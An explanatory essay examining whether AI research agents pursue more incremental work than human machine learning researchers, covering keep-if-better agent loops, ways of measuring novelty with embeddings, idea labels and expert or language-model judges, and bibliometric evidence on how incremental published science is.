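# Whether AI research agents are more incremental than human machine learning researchers

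## The claim that AI agents choose small, safe research

A research agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with tools and a control program that let it carry out several steps of research on its own. The tools usually include a literature search and somewhere to run code. The control program gives the model instructions, returns the result of each step and prompts it for the next. These agents now choose research questions, run experiments and write papers. Many work on machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data, because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

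A common complaint about AI research agents is that, when free to choose what to work on, they play safe by making small changes to something that already works. Such research is called *incremental*. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what human researchers do under the same conditions, which is harder to find out than it sounds.

### What an agent does, and where it chooses

A team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities developed The AI Scientist, a well-documented research agent. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the agent produced machine learning papers for about $15 each, and dozens of more specialised systems have followed.

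*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a subfield named by a human. The system builds an archive of possible projects, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and throws out ideas that look too much like published work. Then it writes code, runs the experiments, keeps notes, draws plots and fills in a blank conference paper section by section. A separate program, also based on a language model, reviews the paper.

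The system makes choices throughout this process. It picks a problem within the subfield and a method to try on it. It also picks which experiment to run next. The newer version keeps a branching tree of experiments and mostly extends the branches that a language model rates as most promising. The system decides when to give up, although its designers partly fixed that in advance by giving the older version at most four attempts to repair a failed experiment. Finally, it decides what to claim, since the same results can be presented modestly or exaggerated.

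An agent can be cautious at one of these points and bold at another, and its designers make some of the choices for it. The older version of The AI Scientist starts from a working program that a human supplies, and it generates new ideas as variations or extensions of the ideas in its archive. A system with that design is likely to produce many variations, even though it is also instructed to act like an ambitious doctoral student who wants to make a significant contribution.

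It helps to distinguish the choice of a project's *direction* (the problem and the reason for working on it) from the choice of its *approach* (the concrete method and experiments used to pursue that direction).

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, for example, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave an agent an image-recognition problem. Many image classifiers divide a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other patch, which is called spatial attention. These classifiers also have channels, each of which records one learned feature across the whole picture, and attention can run between channels instead. The direction was to find out whether a classifier with attention only between channels could compete with the standard kind. The approach was what the agent tried in pursuing that direction: one attention calculation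 or several in parallel, larger or smaller filters, and a compressed form of attention adapted from an earlier published design.

In this run, the humans chose a fairly unusual direction, and most of the agent's experiments were small adjustments. When Safdar and Saadeldin report that their agent was incremental, they are describing how it approached the problem. Their run cannot show what problem it would have chosen for itself.

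### Where the research appears, and who writes it

Machine learning papers often come out first as *preprints*, which researchers post on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for review. For reviewed papers, conferences are generally more prestigious than journals. Conferences also host *workshops*, smaller meetings on a single theme that also review papers but have a lower bar for acceptance. Lu and colleagues report that in 2025 one workshop at ICLR, a leading conference, accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

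ICML (2026), another leading conference, received 24,661 submissions to its *main conference* track and accepted 6,552, about 27%. Most accepted papers appear as posters. A few are selected for the higher rank of *oral presentation*, a talk in front of an audience. Papers.cool's *ICML.2026* (2026) lists 168 oral presentations, fewer than 3% of the accepted papers.

This is a ranking by quality and importance, which may not match boldness. ICML expects its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, to judge a submission's contributions and importance relative to prior work. A careful small improvement can rate well on those criteria.

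Graduate students, their academic supervisors and technology company staff write these papers, often together. The same group may publish in both a conference's main track and its workshops. MCML, a German research centre, had 72 papers in the main track of ICML 2026 and 16 in the workshops (MCML, 2026). "Human researchers" therefore includes both a student with one graphics processor and a thesis deadline and a company team with thousands of processors, and there is no reason to expect the two to take the same risks.

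### The keep-if-better loop

Much of the evidence for the complaint comes from people who have run one simple kind of agent. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small program called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It lets an agent edit only one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and checks one score, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change. The agent repeats this about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times a night.

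The loop works because the score is a single unambiguous number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so nobody has to judge whether a result is interesting.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments.

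In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, one reader remarked that the agent's improvements all looked like changes to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. Another noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the arbitrary numbers from which training starts, so a better score from a new seed is luck.

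Karpathy agreed that many of the changes were tuning, though not all. He added that the model seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively, and that models seem "cagy" and "scared" when a problem is a little too open-ended. This is an experienced researcher's impression of a tool running on default instructions that he had deliberately left rough. He attributed the lack of novel research to "half capability issue and half skill issue". By "skill" he presumably meant the skill of the people who set up the agents.

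### The claim at full strength

Safdar and Saadeldin make the most detailed case. Their agent ran roughly a hundred experiments over ten weeks, under the same rule of keeping a change only if it beat the best design so far. In the second and third of three phases, every proposal extended that design. The agent never returned to an abandoned branch, even during long stretches without progress. Near the end, it gained about a quarter of a percentage point from the compressed form of attention, then tried five variations on it in a row, which all failed. During this stretch it repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another similar change.

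They attribute most of this to the rule. A loop that keeps only the best design so far and accepts only immediate improvements is a greedy hill-climbing search. It gets stuck when no single change helps, even if it could reach a better design by first accepting a worse one. It cannot develop two rival designs at once, or combine two changes that each do harm alone but would help together. A human researcher who followed the same rule would also look incremental.

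Giving up early on failed runs can also push agents toward small changes. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on Karpathy's program, describes instructions to try a few repairs when a run crashes and then give up. An ambitious rewrite can crash in more ways than a change to the learning rate, so agents following these instructions may be more likely to abandon it.

The rule explains only part of the agent's behavior. After a bold idea failed, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent went back to modest proposals for several rounds, even though it was allowed to try another bold one. It changed course only when a human prompted it. It also kept returning to a few famous papers when it searched the literature. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute both habits to the language model itself.

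That split comes from one agent on one problem, and the researchers call it a hypothesis for others to test. Part of the evidence for the workflow's influence is also weaker than it first looks. Between the first two stages of the project, the share of experiments that changed the program's code, and not only its settings, rose from 5% to 76% with the same underlying model. But at that point the humans had given the agent access to the literature, permission to edit code and encouragement to try new mechanisms, so the increase doesn't reveal much about the agent's own taste in research.

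Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state the general claim most plainly in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They write that automated loops tend to drift toward "local refinements of whichever metric they optimise" and away from the hypotheses behind the experiments. One of their earlier loops, which trained simulated four-legged robots to cross rooms full of obstacles, had drifted this way. So they built a new system in which, before each experiment, the agent had to record a prediction and the result that would refute it, and nobody could alter the record afterwards. They ran it twice, once guided by a stored profile of one researcher's preferences and once without the profile. Neither run drifted, and in both the agent refuted about three quarters of its hypotheses.

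That suggests the drift can be corrected. However, both runs used the new records, so they can only be compared with the group's earlier experience, not with a third run under the old rule. Each experiment also still changed one aspect of an existing setup, so an agent can test its hypotheses honestly and still work in small steps.

A related worry is about what agents work on, not only how they work. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through a series of steps that each looked sensible, ends up comparing prompts on benchmarks. The example does not show how often this happens.

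The strongest version of the claim is that agents stay close to whatever already works because the usual loop rewards only immediate gains, the models return to safer ideas after failures, and they recall widely known papers best. On this view, running more experiments would not help much, because each one starts from the last success.

### The rival view

Other researchers could accept much of this without seeing it as a serious problem. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, start from the view that scientific progress rarely comes from a single "Eureka" moment and mostly comes from hundreds of scientists building on one another's work. They gave agents a shared archive in which to post reports and read earlier ones. Humans set the goal of raising a small language model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, through better prompting, and the agents devised the approaches.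 Across 40 agent-written papers, the best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, mostly in small gains.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applies the same idea to the whole field in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He argues that most progress in AI comes from taking a system that works, making part of it bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive only occasionally. If he is right, even fairly uncreative agents could push AI forward, though more slowly than inventive ones would. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the argument rests on the history of the field, which anyone can check.

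*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, doubts that this goes far enough. It predicts that agents will speed up narrow work with a checkable result, such as making existing systems more efficient. But it argues that much research has no such result to measure progress against, and that such research requires backtracking and considering unconventional approaches. Both camps can agree on what a keep-if-better loop does well, but they disagree about how much research resembles one.

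The claim combines three questions, one of which is whether agents are more incremental than people. Safdar and Saadeldin did not compare agents with a human working on the same problem with the same compute, and they say that comparison is the experiment most likely to strengthen or overturn their claims.

Whether agents seem especially cautious also depends on which people they are compared with. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy had spent months tuning his training setup by hand before an agent, in a single night, found fine adjustments he had missed. The agent does not look especially cautious compared with a researcher doing that job, but it would compared with the inventors of the transformer.

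Whether it matters that agents choose small, safe research depends on how machine learning advances. An agent that makes small improvements cheaply is worth having if they account for most progress. But if progress depends on rare departures from existing designs, even many such agents could spend a year refining one design without making a major advance.

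## What "incremental" means and how it is measured

People who call research incremental may have any of five complaints in mind. One is that the work makes only small changes to an existing design, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did. Another is that it moves to a less ambitious question, as happened when an agent began with the theoretical limits of reasoning and finished by comparing prompts. One project often deserves several of these complaints, which is probably why a single word covers them all. But a project can deserve one without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

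### Five properties

A project is a *short step* from prior work if it changes little of what already exists, even if its effect is large. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft changed an image classifier so that each block of layers added its input to its output, which takes about one line of code. Until then, networks had tended to get worse beyond a certain depth. This change let the team train a network of 152 layers, and transformers use the same technique today.

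*Narrowness* is a property of a set of ideas, not of a single idea. Suppose ten teams all propose replacing the standard way of training neural networks with the same untested method from neuroscience. Each proposal is far from normal practice and might matter a great deal, but the ten together contain hardly more ideas than one.

*Recombination* means building an idea out of known parts. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined two well-known methods, neural networks and tree search. Its goal was still ambitious, and it had a large effect on the field.

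A project has *low ambition* if its aim is small, meaning that little would change if it worked. A researcher who invents new mathematics only to explain why one dataset gives odd scores has a small aim, even though the mathematics may be very different from earlier work and others may later find it valuable.

An idea has *low importance* if little eventually comes of it. For example, a proposal to stop models from ever memorizing their training data by setting the size of each training step from tide tables is ambitious and unlike anything in the literature, but it has low importance because it is useless.

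From here on, *incremental* means only that a project is a short step from existing work.

Real proposals usually mix these properties. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave the same five papers about learning from networks of linked items to five agent designs, all running on the same language model. One paper used random walks along the links, and another used polynomials. The agents proposed PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba, which all build on random walks, polynomials or both. These recombinations cover a narrow range, but any of them might still work well.

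### How a text becomes an arrow

Researchers measure how far an idea is from earlier work by putting a number on the difference between two texts, usually with an *embedding model*. This is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and on pairs that don't, adjusting the network until related texts get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones. The developers don't decide in advance what each number stands for.

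Two numbers can describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, one giving how far it goes to the right and the other how far it goes up. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the embedding model that Tang and Yang used, produces 2,560 numbers for each text, which describe an arrow in 2,560 dimensions. Any two of these arrows still have an angle between them, and a small angle means that the model represents the two texts as similar.

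*Cosine distance* turns that angle, θ, into a number:

$$d = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Cosine distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for arrows that point in opposite directions. If both arrows have length 1, you can compute the cosine by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The distance is not proportional to the angle. It is 0.015 at 10 degrees and 0.060 at 20 degrees, so an idea with four times the distance of another is at only about twice the angle.

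### Distance from the seed papers and breadth of the set

The papers that an agent starts from are its seed literature. Tang and Yang add up the arrows of the five seed papers and rescale the result to length 1, which gives the *centroid*, the average direction of the seed. *Exploration distance* is the cosine distance between an idea and this centroid. With $\mathbf{e}_x$ for the embedding of an idea or paper $x$, scaled to length 1:

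$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{\sum_{p}\mathbf{e}_p}{\left\lVert\sum_{p}\mathbf{e}_p\right\rVert}, \qquad \text{distance}(x) = 1 - \mathbf{e}_x\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

Here $p$ runs over the seed papers. *Exploration breadth* leaves out the seed. It is the average cosine distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ ideas:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

A two-dimensional example shows how differently the two can behave. Suppose the seed centroid points to 0 degrees, three agent ideas point to 40, 42 and 44 degrees, and three human ideas point to -20, 0 and 20 degrees.

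The agent ideas are at distances 0.234, 0.257 and 0.281 from the seed, and the human ideas are at 0.060, 0 and 0.060. For breadth, the agent ideas are 2, 2 and 4 degrees apart, so their pairwise distances are 0.0006, 0.0006 and 0.0024. The human ideas are 20, 20 and 40 degrees apart, so theirs are 0.060, 0.060 and 0.234.

| | Directions | Mean distance from seed | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ideas | 40°, 42°, 44° | 0.257 | 0.001 |
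| Human ideas | -20°, 0°, 20° | 0.040 | 0.118 |

The agents went more than six times as far from the seed as the humans by this measure, but they all went to the same place. Someone who reported only distance would call them adventurous, and someone who reported only breadth would call them narrow. (Tang and Yang's actual agents scored below human papers on both.)

Each measure can be misleading. Suppose two seed papers point to -30 and 30 degrees, so their centroid is at 0. An exact copy of one of them has an exploration distance of 0.134, while a new idea that blends the two equally has a distance of 0, so the copy scores as more exploratory. Breadth can be higher for a set that contains fewer different ideas. Four different ideas spread evenly over 60 degrees have a breadth of 0.191, while two pairs of identical ideas, 60 degrees apart, have a breadth of 0.333.

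The largest limitation of text distance is that it does not measure ambition or the size of an effect. Before computing embeddings, Tang and Yang used a language model to reduce every paper and proposal to its research question and method, to make the two kinds of text comparable. The calculation therefore leaves out results. A description of an image classifier with one added connection is close to a description of the classifier without it, regardless of how much the connection changes accuracy. Text can also score well just by being unlike machine learning papers, as the tide tables would.

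*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) provides direct evidence that text distance can fail to capture how incremental a research question is. The study reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 published computer science papers, then gave six language models the background papers behind each question and asked for five new questions. Experts who compared the two kinds often described the models' questions as small tweaks to a background paper, yet the models' questions were farther from the background in text distance than the human researchers' questions. Where there was a single background paper, the researchers' questions had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.612, against 0.550 to 0.602 for the models' (higher means closer). A second embedding model also placed the researchers' questions closest but gave them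 a similarity of only 0.538, so distances from different embedding models are not comparable.

Embeddings detect copying well, but an idea assembled from parts of several papers can still score as new. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested measures that compare a paper with its neighbors in the earlier literature rather than with a centroid. They added material to that literature and checked whether the paper's novelty score fell, as it should. When they added a copy or paraphrase of the whole paper, the scores from the two best embedding measures fell at least 97% of the time. When they scattered a quarter of the paper's claims over several earlier papers, those scores fell only 66% and 53% of the time.

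### Counting types of idea

Recombination needs a different measure, based on how an idea combines its parts. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave each idea one of seven main labels for the reason to pursue it, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a gap between two separate literatures. They also gave it one of seven for its method, such as a formal derivation, an extension to new settings or a synthesis of existing approaches. The share of ideas that bridge literatures or synthesize approaches is a rough measure of recombination, and by that measure ideas from language models are far more recombinant than those in human papers.

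Two formulas compare the full distributions. Let $P(c)$ be the share of one group's ideas that have type $c$, and $Q(c)$ the share in another group. *Total variation distance* is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|P(c)-Q(c)\right|$$

This is the fraction of one group's ideas that would have to change type for the two distributions to match. It runs from 0 to 1. *Normalized entropy* describes a single group, with $k$ types available:

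$$H(P) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{c}P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

It is 1 if the group spreads its ideas evenly over all types and 0 if every idea has the same type.

Suppose ideas fall into four types. Humans put 25% of their ideas in each, and an agent puts 70% in the first and 10% in each of the others. The total variation distance between them is 0.45. The humans' entropy is 1 and the agent's is 0.68. A second agent that puts 70% in the second type and 10% in each of the others has the same entropy and the same distance from the humans, but its distance from the first agent is 0.60. Neither entropy nor distance from the humans shows which type an agent favors, so a reader has to look at the shares.

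Labels are also coarse. "Synthesis" could cover both AlphaGo and a forced combination of two unrelated methods. A language model assigned the labels, and Chen and colleagues compared its labels with those of two members of their team on 150 papers. Agreement was 0.84 for the reason and 0.81 for the method, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but they had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories.

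Tang and Yang instead label whether each idea contains a research question that is absent from the seed papers, and whether it contains a method that is absent from them. This comes close to separating new directions from new approaches, a distinction that embeddings blur. Three language models agreed on the question label for 74% of the ideas and on the method label for 78%. The check used no human labels, so it measures agreement among the models but not their accuracy.

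Eventual importance is even harder to measure, because a proposal has no citations. Tang and Yang estimate it by averaging the citation scores of the 20 published papers nearest to the proposal in the embedding space. They tested this on 16,500 human papers whose citations they knew, and the correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.155, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The method estimates whether an idea is close to well-cited papers, so a brilliant proposal and a botched one on the same topic would get nearly the same score.

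### Novelty ratings by experts

An expert can recognize a small change with large consequences, or a distant idea that makes no sense. But experts often disagree. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examines 98 research ideas about language processing from a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which several experts rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 10. Two experts gave an idea the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Averages over many ideas can still be informative, although expert ratings are biased as well as noisy.

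Reviewers' novelty ratings also mix novelty with quality. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked its reviewers to score novelty separately. Liu and Zhai selected the 100 papers with the highest technical novelty scores and the 100 with the lowest, using only papers on which the reviewers agreed. For 93.5% of these papers, a high score went with acceptance or a low score with rejection. Reviewers may reject work because it is unoriginal, but a measure tested against these scores can still appear to predict novelty when it only predicts acceptance.

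RAG-Novelty is an automatic judge in which a language model rates a paper after receiving information about related work. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores, but there was no correlation among accepted papers alone. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with that of a random other paper, the overall correlation only fell to 0.68, so the judge's scores probably reflected how good the title and abstract sounded.

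Instead of using ratings, some benchmarks check whether a model arrives at the idea that human researchers later published. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that this compares a proposal with one particular paper, not with everything already known. A proposal can therefore be original even if it misses that paper's idea.

### Novelty ratings by language models

Experts are slow and expensive, so many projects use a language model to judge novelty. On some tests these models look about as good as people. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correlation between a model's scores and a human's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two humans. In its own test, however, the paper compares the model with the experts' combined score, but compares the experts only with one another. A combined score is less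 noisy than one person's, which makes a high correlation easier for the model to reach.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares its panel of judges with an adjusted human baseline on the same 98 ideas. The panel reached a correlation of 0.391, which is 0.008 below the baseline. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from -0.30 to +0.25, so the panel could be much worse than a human expert or noticeably better.

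Sinhahajari and colleagues found a clear conflict. In 50 of their cases, they compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. Two experts, who did not know the source of each question, and two language models chose the less obvious one.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
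| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and the two models did in 52%. An expert and a model agreed in only 22% to 40%. If each had chosen at random, at the overall rates in the table, an expert and a model would have agreed in about 19% to 36% of cases, so the models' verdicts were almost no help in predicting the experts'. The two experts would have agreed about half the time by the same calculation, so their 60% is not much better than chance.

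The comparison puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage in one respect. The papers' questions came from well-cited work that had already passed review, and a language model had worded them with knowledge of what each paper went on to contribute. That may explain why the experts preferred them, but not why the model judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions.

Sinhahajari and colleagues suspected that the judges were overlooking how "source-bound" a question was, meaning how closely it was tied to one background paper, dataset or metric. When they asked about this directly, the same two models rated the authors' question as less source-bound in 82% and 90% of cases. These verdicts matched Expert 1's choices of the less obvious question 72% and 76% of the time, which the researchers treat as strong agreement. But Expert 1 and both models chose the authors' question most of the time, so random choices made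 at the same rates would have matched in about 66% and 71% of cases. The models' verdicts matched Expert 2's choices no more often than chance would predict.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini used to write questions. Its questions became less source-bound, matching the authors' questions on average. But Gemini, acting as judge, rated the new questions as less original, at 1.90 out of 3 instead of 2.39. A team that used this judge to select ideas could end up favoring the source-bound questions that experts had complained about.

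*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a better result. GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two proposals was more original in about 72% of roughly 60 comparisons. That figure leaves out ties, which makes agreement easier, and with so few comparisons the true rate could be ten percentage points higher or lower.

The largest test points the other way, though it covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, not machine learning. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. None of three language models reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any quality, including novelty. Embedding distance was near chance at picking which of two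 hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the right hypothesis 69% of the time in biology. So expert ratings have some consistent patterns that a model can learn, even if models that weren't trained on those ratings don't pick them up.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which tests language models on 1,381 ideas that human experts had judged, also reports that the models rarely rate an idea as either highly novel or not novel at all, although their written reasons resemble the experts'. This is a problem for a study of incremental research because it shrinks the difference in scores between a bold proposal and a trivial one.

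When a language model judges novelty, the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) paired highly rated ICLR submissions, whose originality no reviewer had disputed, with ideas that an older language model had produced in a single attempt. The more novel idea in each pair should have been easy to identify. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and another omitted that sentence. Switching prompts reversed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, so one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, even if the labels are unreliable. The switch also pushed its accuracy below 50%.

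Of the usual remedies, letting judges read related papers helped some judges and harmed others, and extra reasoning often made no difference. Sternlicht and colleagues also used the judges to compare stronger and weaker idea generators. Changing only the judges' prompt changed the stronger generator's win rate by up to 29 percentage points, so a sizable novelty gap between agents and humans could come from the judge's instructions alone.

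## How incremental published machine learning research is

An agent's novelty score means little unless human work is scored the same way. Most studies use published papers for this comparison because they are easy to collect. Those papers also seem fairly incremental, but the degree is hard to determine because some of the best measurements come from other sciences and the most famous one is disputed.

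### What reviewers look for

Machine learning has three leading general conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). None requires a new method. NeurIPS tells its 2026 reviewers that a paper can be original if it shows something new about existing methods or combines known techniques for a well-explained reason. ICML gives almost the same advice. ICLR tells reviewers that a paper doesn't have to beat the best existing result, as long as it convincingly demonstrates new and relevant knowledge.

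ICML also tells reviewers that a paper can be technically sound even if its contributions are "modest or incremental", and that they should score soundness separately from significance and originality. To get even a "weak accept" overall, though, a paper needs a contribution that others are likely to build on. A small step can meet that standard if it is useful, as the one-line change behind very deep networks was.

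NeurIPS has a separate category, "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas that are too large to validate in a single paper. Reviewers hold these submissions to a higher standard of originality and still expect strong support for every claim. NeurIPS contrasts this with workshops, where authors may present partly supported ideas. Researchers therefore have a good reason to send bold ideas to workshops when they have only partly tested them.

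These instructions describe what the organizers want, and reviewers may not follow them. The ICLR scores that Liu and Zhai analyzed suggest reviewers penalize work they consider unoriginal. But that comparison used only the papers with the highest and lowest novelty scores, so it provides little evidence about how reviewers treat ordinary, mildly original papers.

### What papers claim and what they test on

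For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, read the main non-technical parts sentence by sentence, and noted every quality that each paper's authors presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, building on past work in 88% and novelty in 77%. Novelty and building on past work must therefore both have come up in at least 65% of the papers.

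The novelty was mostly technical, meaning a new method or theoretical result. Very few authors promoted their paper as a new application of an existing method, and authors rarely criticized the datasets, methods or goals of earlier papers. Birhane and colleagues argue that the pressure to keep testing on the same datasets gives the field a "conservative bent".

The percentages describe how authors present their work, which may differ from how incremental it was. One sentence counted as building on past work even though it only reported that a new method ran faster than several older ones. Pairs of annotators also agreed only moderately about which values a paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). These papers are among the field's most cited, so they are a poor guide to the average paper.

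The reuse of datasets is easier to measure. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated how unevenly the papers on each task used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If there are $n$ datasets and papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the version corrected for small samples is

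$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_{j}x_j}$$

A task's Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with four datasets has a coefficient of 0.60 if one dataset accounts for 70% of the uses and each of the others for 10%. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

Koch and colleagues estimate that the concentration of dataset use rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The rise was smaller in language processing. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers were still creating new datasets, but other researchers used them less. For example, only about 7% of papers on generating images used datasets built for that purpose.

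This is evidence of narrowness, but a paper can take a large step while using a standard dataset. Kaiming He's team tested its 152-layer network on ImageNet, a very widely used image collection, so others could easily see how much the change had helped. Koch and colleagues also think some concentration is healthy, because a field needs shared tests to compare results. Still, researchers who spend years raising the score on one dataset are doing something similar to the keep-if-better loop, but more slowly.

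Topics show a similar pattern. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the thematic diversity of AI preprints had stagnated, and that research involving companies was less diverse than university research.

Recombination seems to be common in human work too, though less so than in the language models' ideas that Chen and colleagues studied. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) scored papers from many sciences by how unusual the combinations of journals in their references were. Papers that used deep learning averaged 0.81, against 0.74 for other papers, although the two groups overlapped heavily. With computer science journals excluded, the deep learning papers scored lower on average than the others. Much of their apparent novelty therefore came from citing computer science alongside another field, as a biologist would when borrowing a known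 tool.

### What caution and risk earn

Some of the best evidence on how often scientists take risks comes from biomedicine and chemistry. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) used millions of abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals when an abstract connected them. A paper could introduce a chemical new to the network, link two known chemicals for the first time, or repeat an existing link. Roughly six in ten papers made no new link.

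Papers with new links were more likely to become highly cited, but the researchers estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. A scientist who wants a steady record would therefore do better to repeat known links. Winners of major prizes had pursued new links more often, which the researchers explain as occasional gambles on an extraordinary result.

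Novel work may also have to wait for recognition. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that had little in common. Only about 11% of the papers they studied did this. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations over about fifteen years, but not over the first three, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A doctoral student who needs a job in three years may reasonably avoid that kind of project.

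Machine learning could be different. An experiment often takes hours or days instead of months, so a risky idea that fails wastes less time. On the other hand, an idea that takes several years to gain recognition might be obsolete by then.

### The disruption index

Citations can also show whether a paper replaced the work before it or added to it. The *disruption index*, also called the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"), looks at later papers and asks whether they cite a paper alone or together with its references. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula as

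$$CD_t = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

$N_F$ is the number of papers in the next $t$ years (usually five) that cite the paper but none of its references. $N_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from -1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that displaces it.

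Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 - 20)/100, or 0.40. If the references are famous and 920 later papers, rather than 20, cite only them, the index drops to 0.04, even though the new paper still has 80 citations.

An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while Kohn and Sham's paper on calculating the behavior of electrons, a foundation of modern computational chemistry, scores -0.22. Citation habits in machine learning probably push its papers toward the low end. Researchers usually compare a new image classifier with older ones, for example, and later papers then cite the whole group.

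In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption index had fallen steeply across the sciences, based on about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the reported fall at around 90% between 1945 and 2010. Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) reported that the number of highly disruptive papers held steady, so they became a smaller share of a growing literature.

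Holst and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software hid 972,161 papers with that score from Park's charts, but the trend he calculated still included them. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no listed references. When Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of those papers, 93% had references in the original document.

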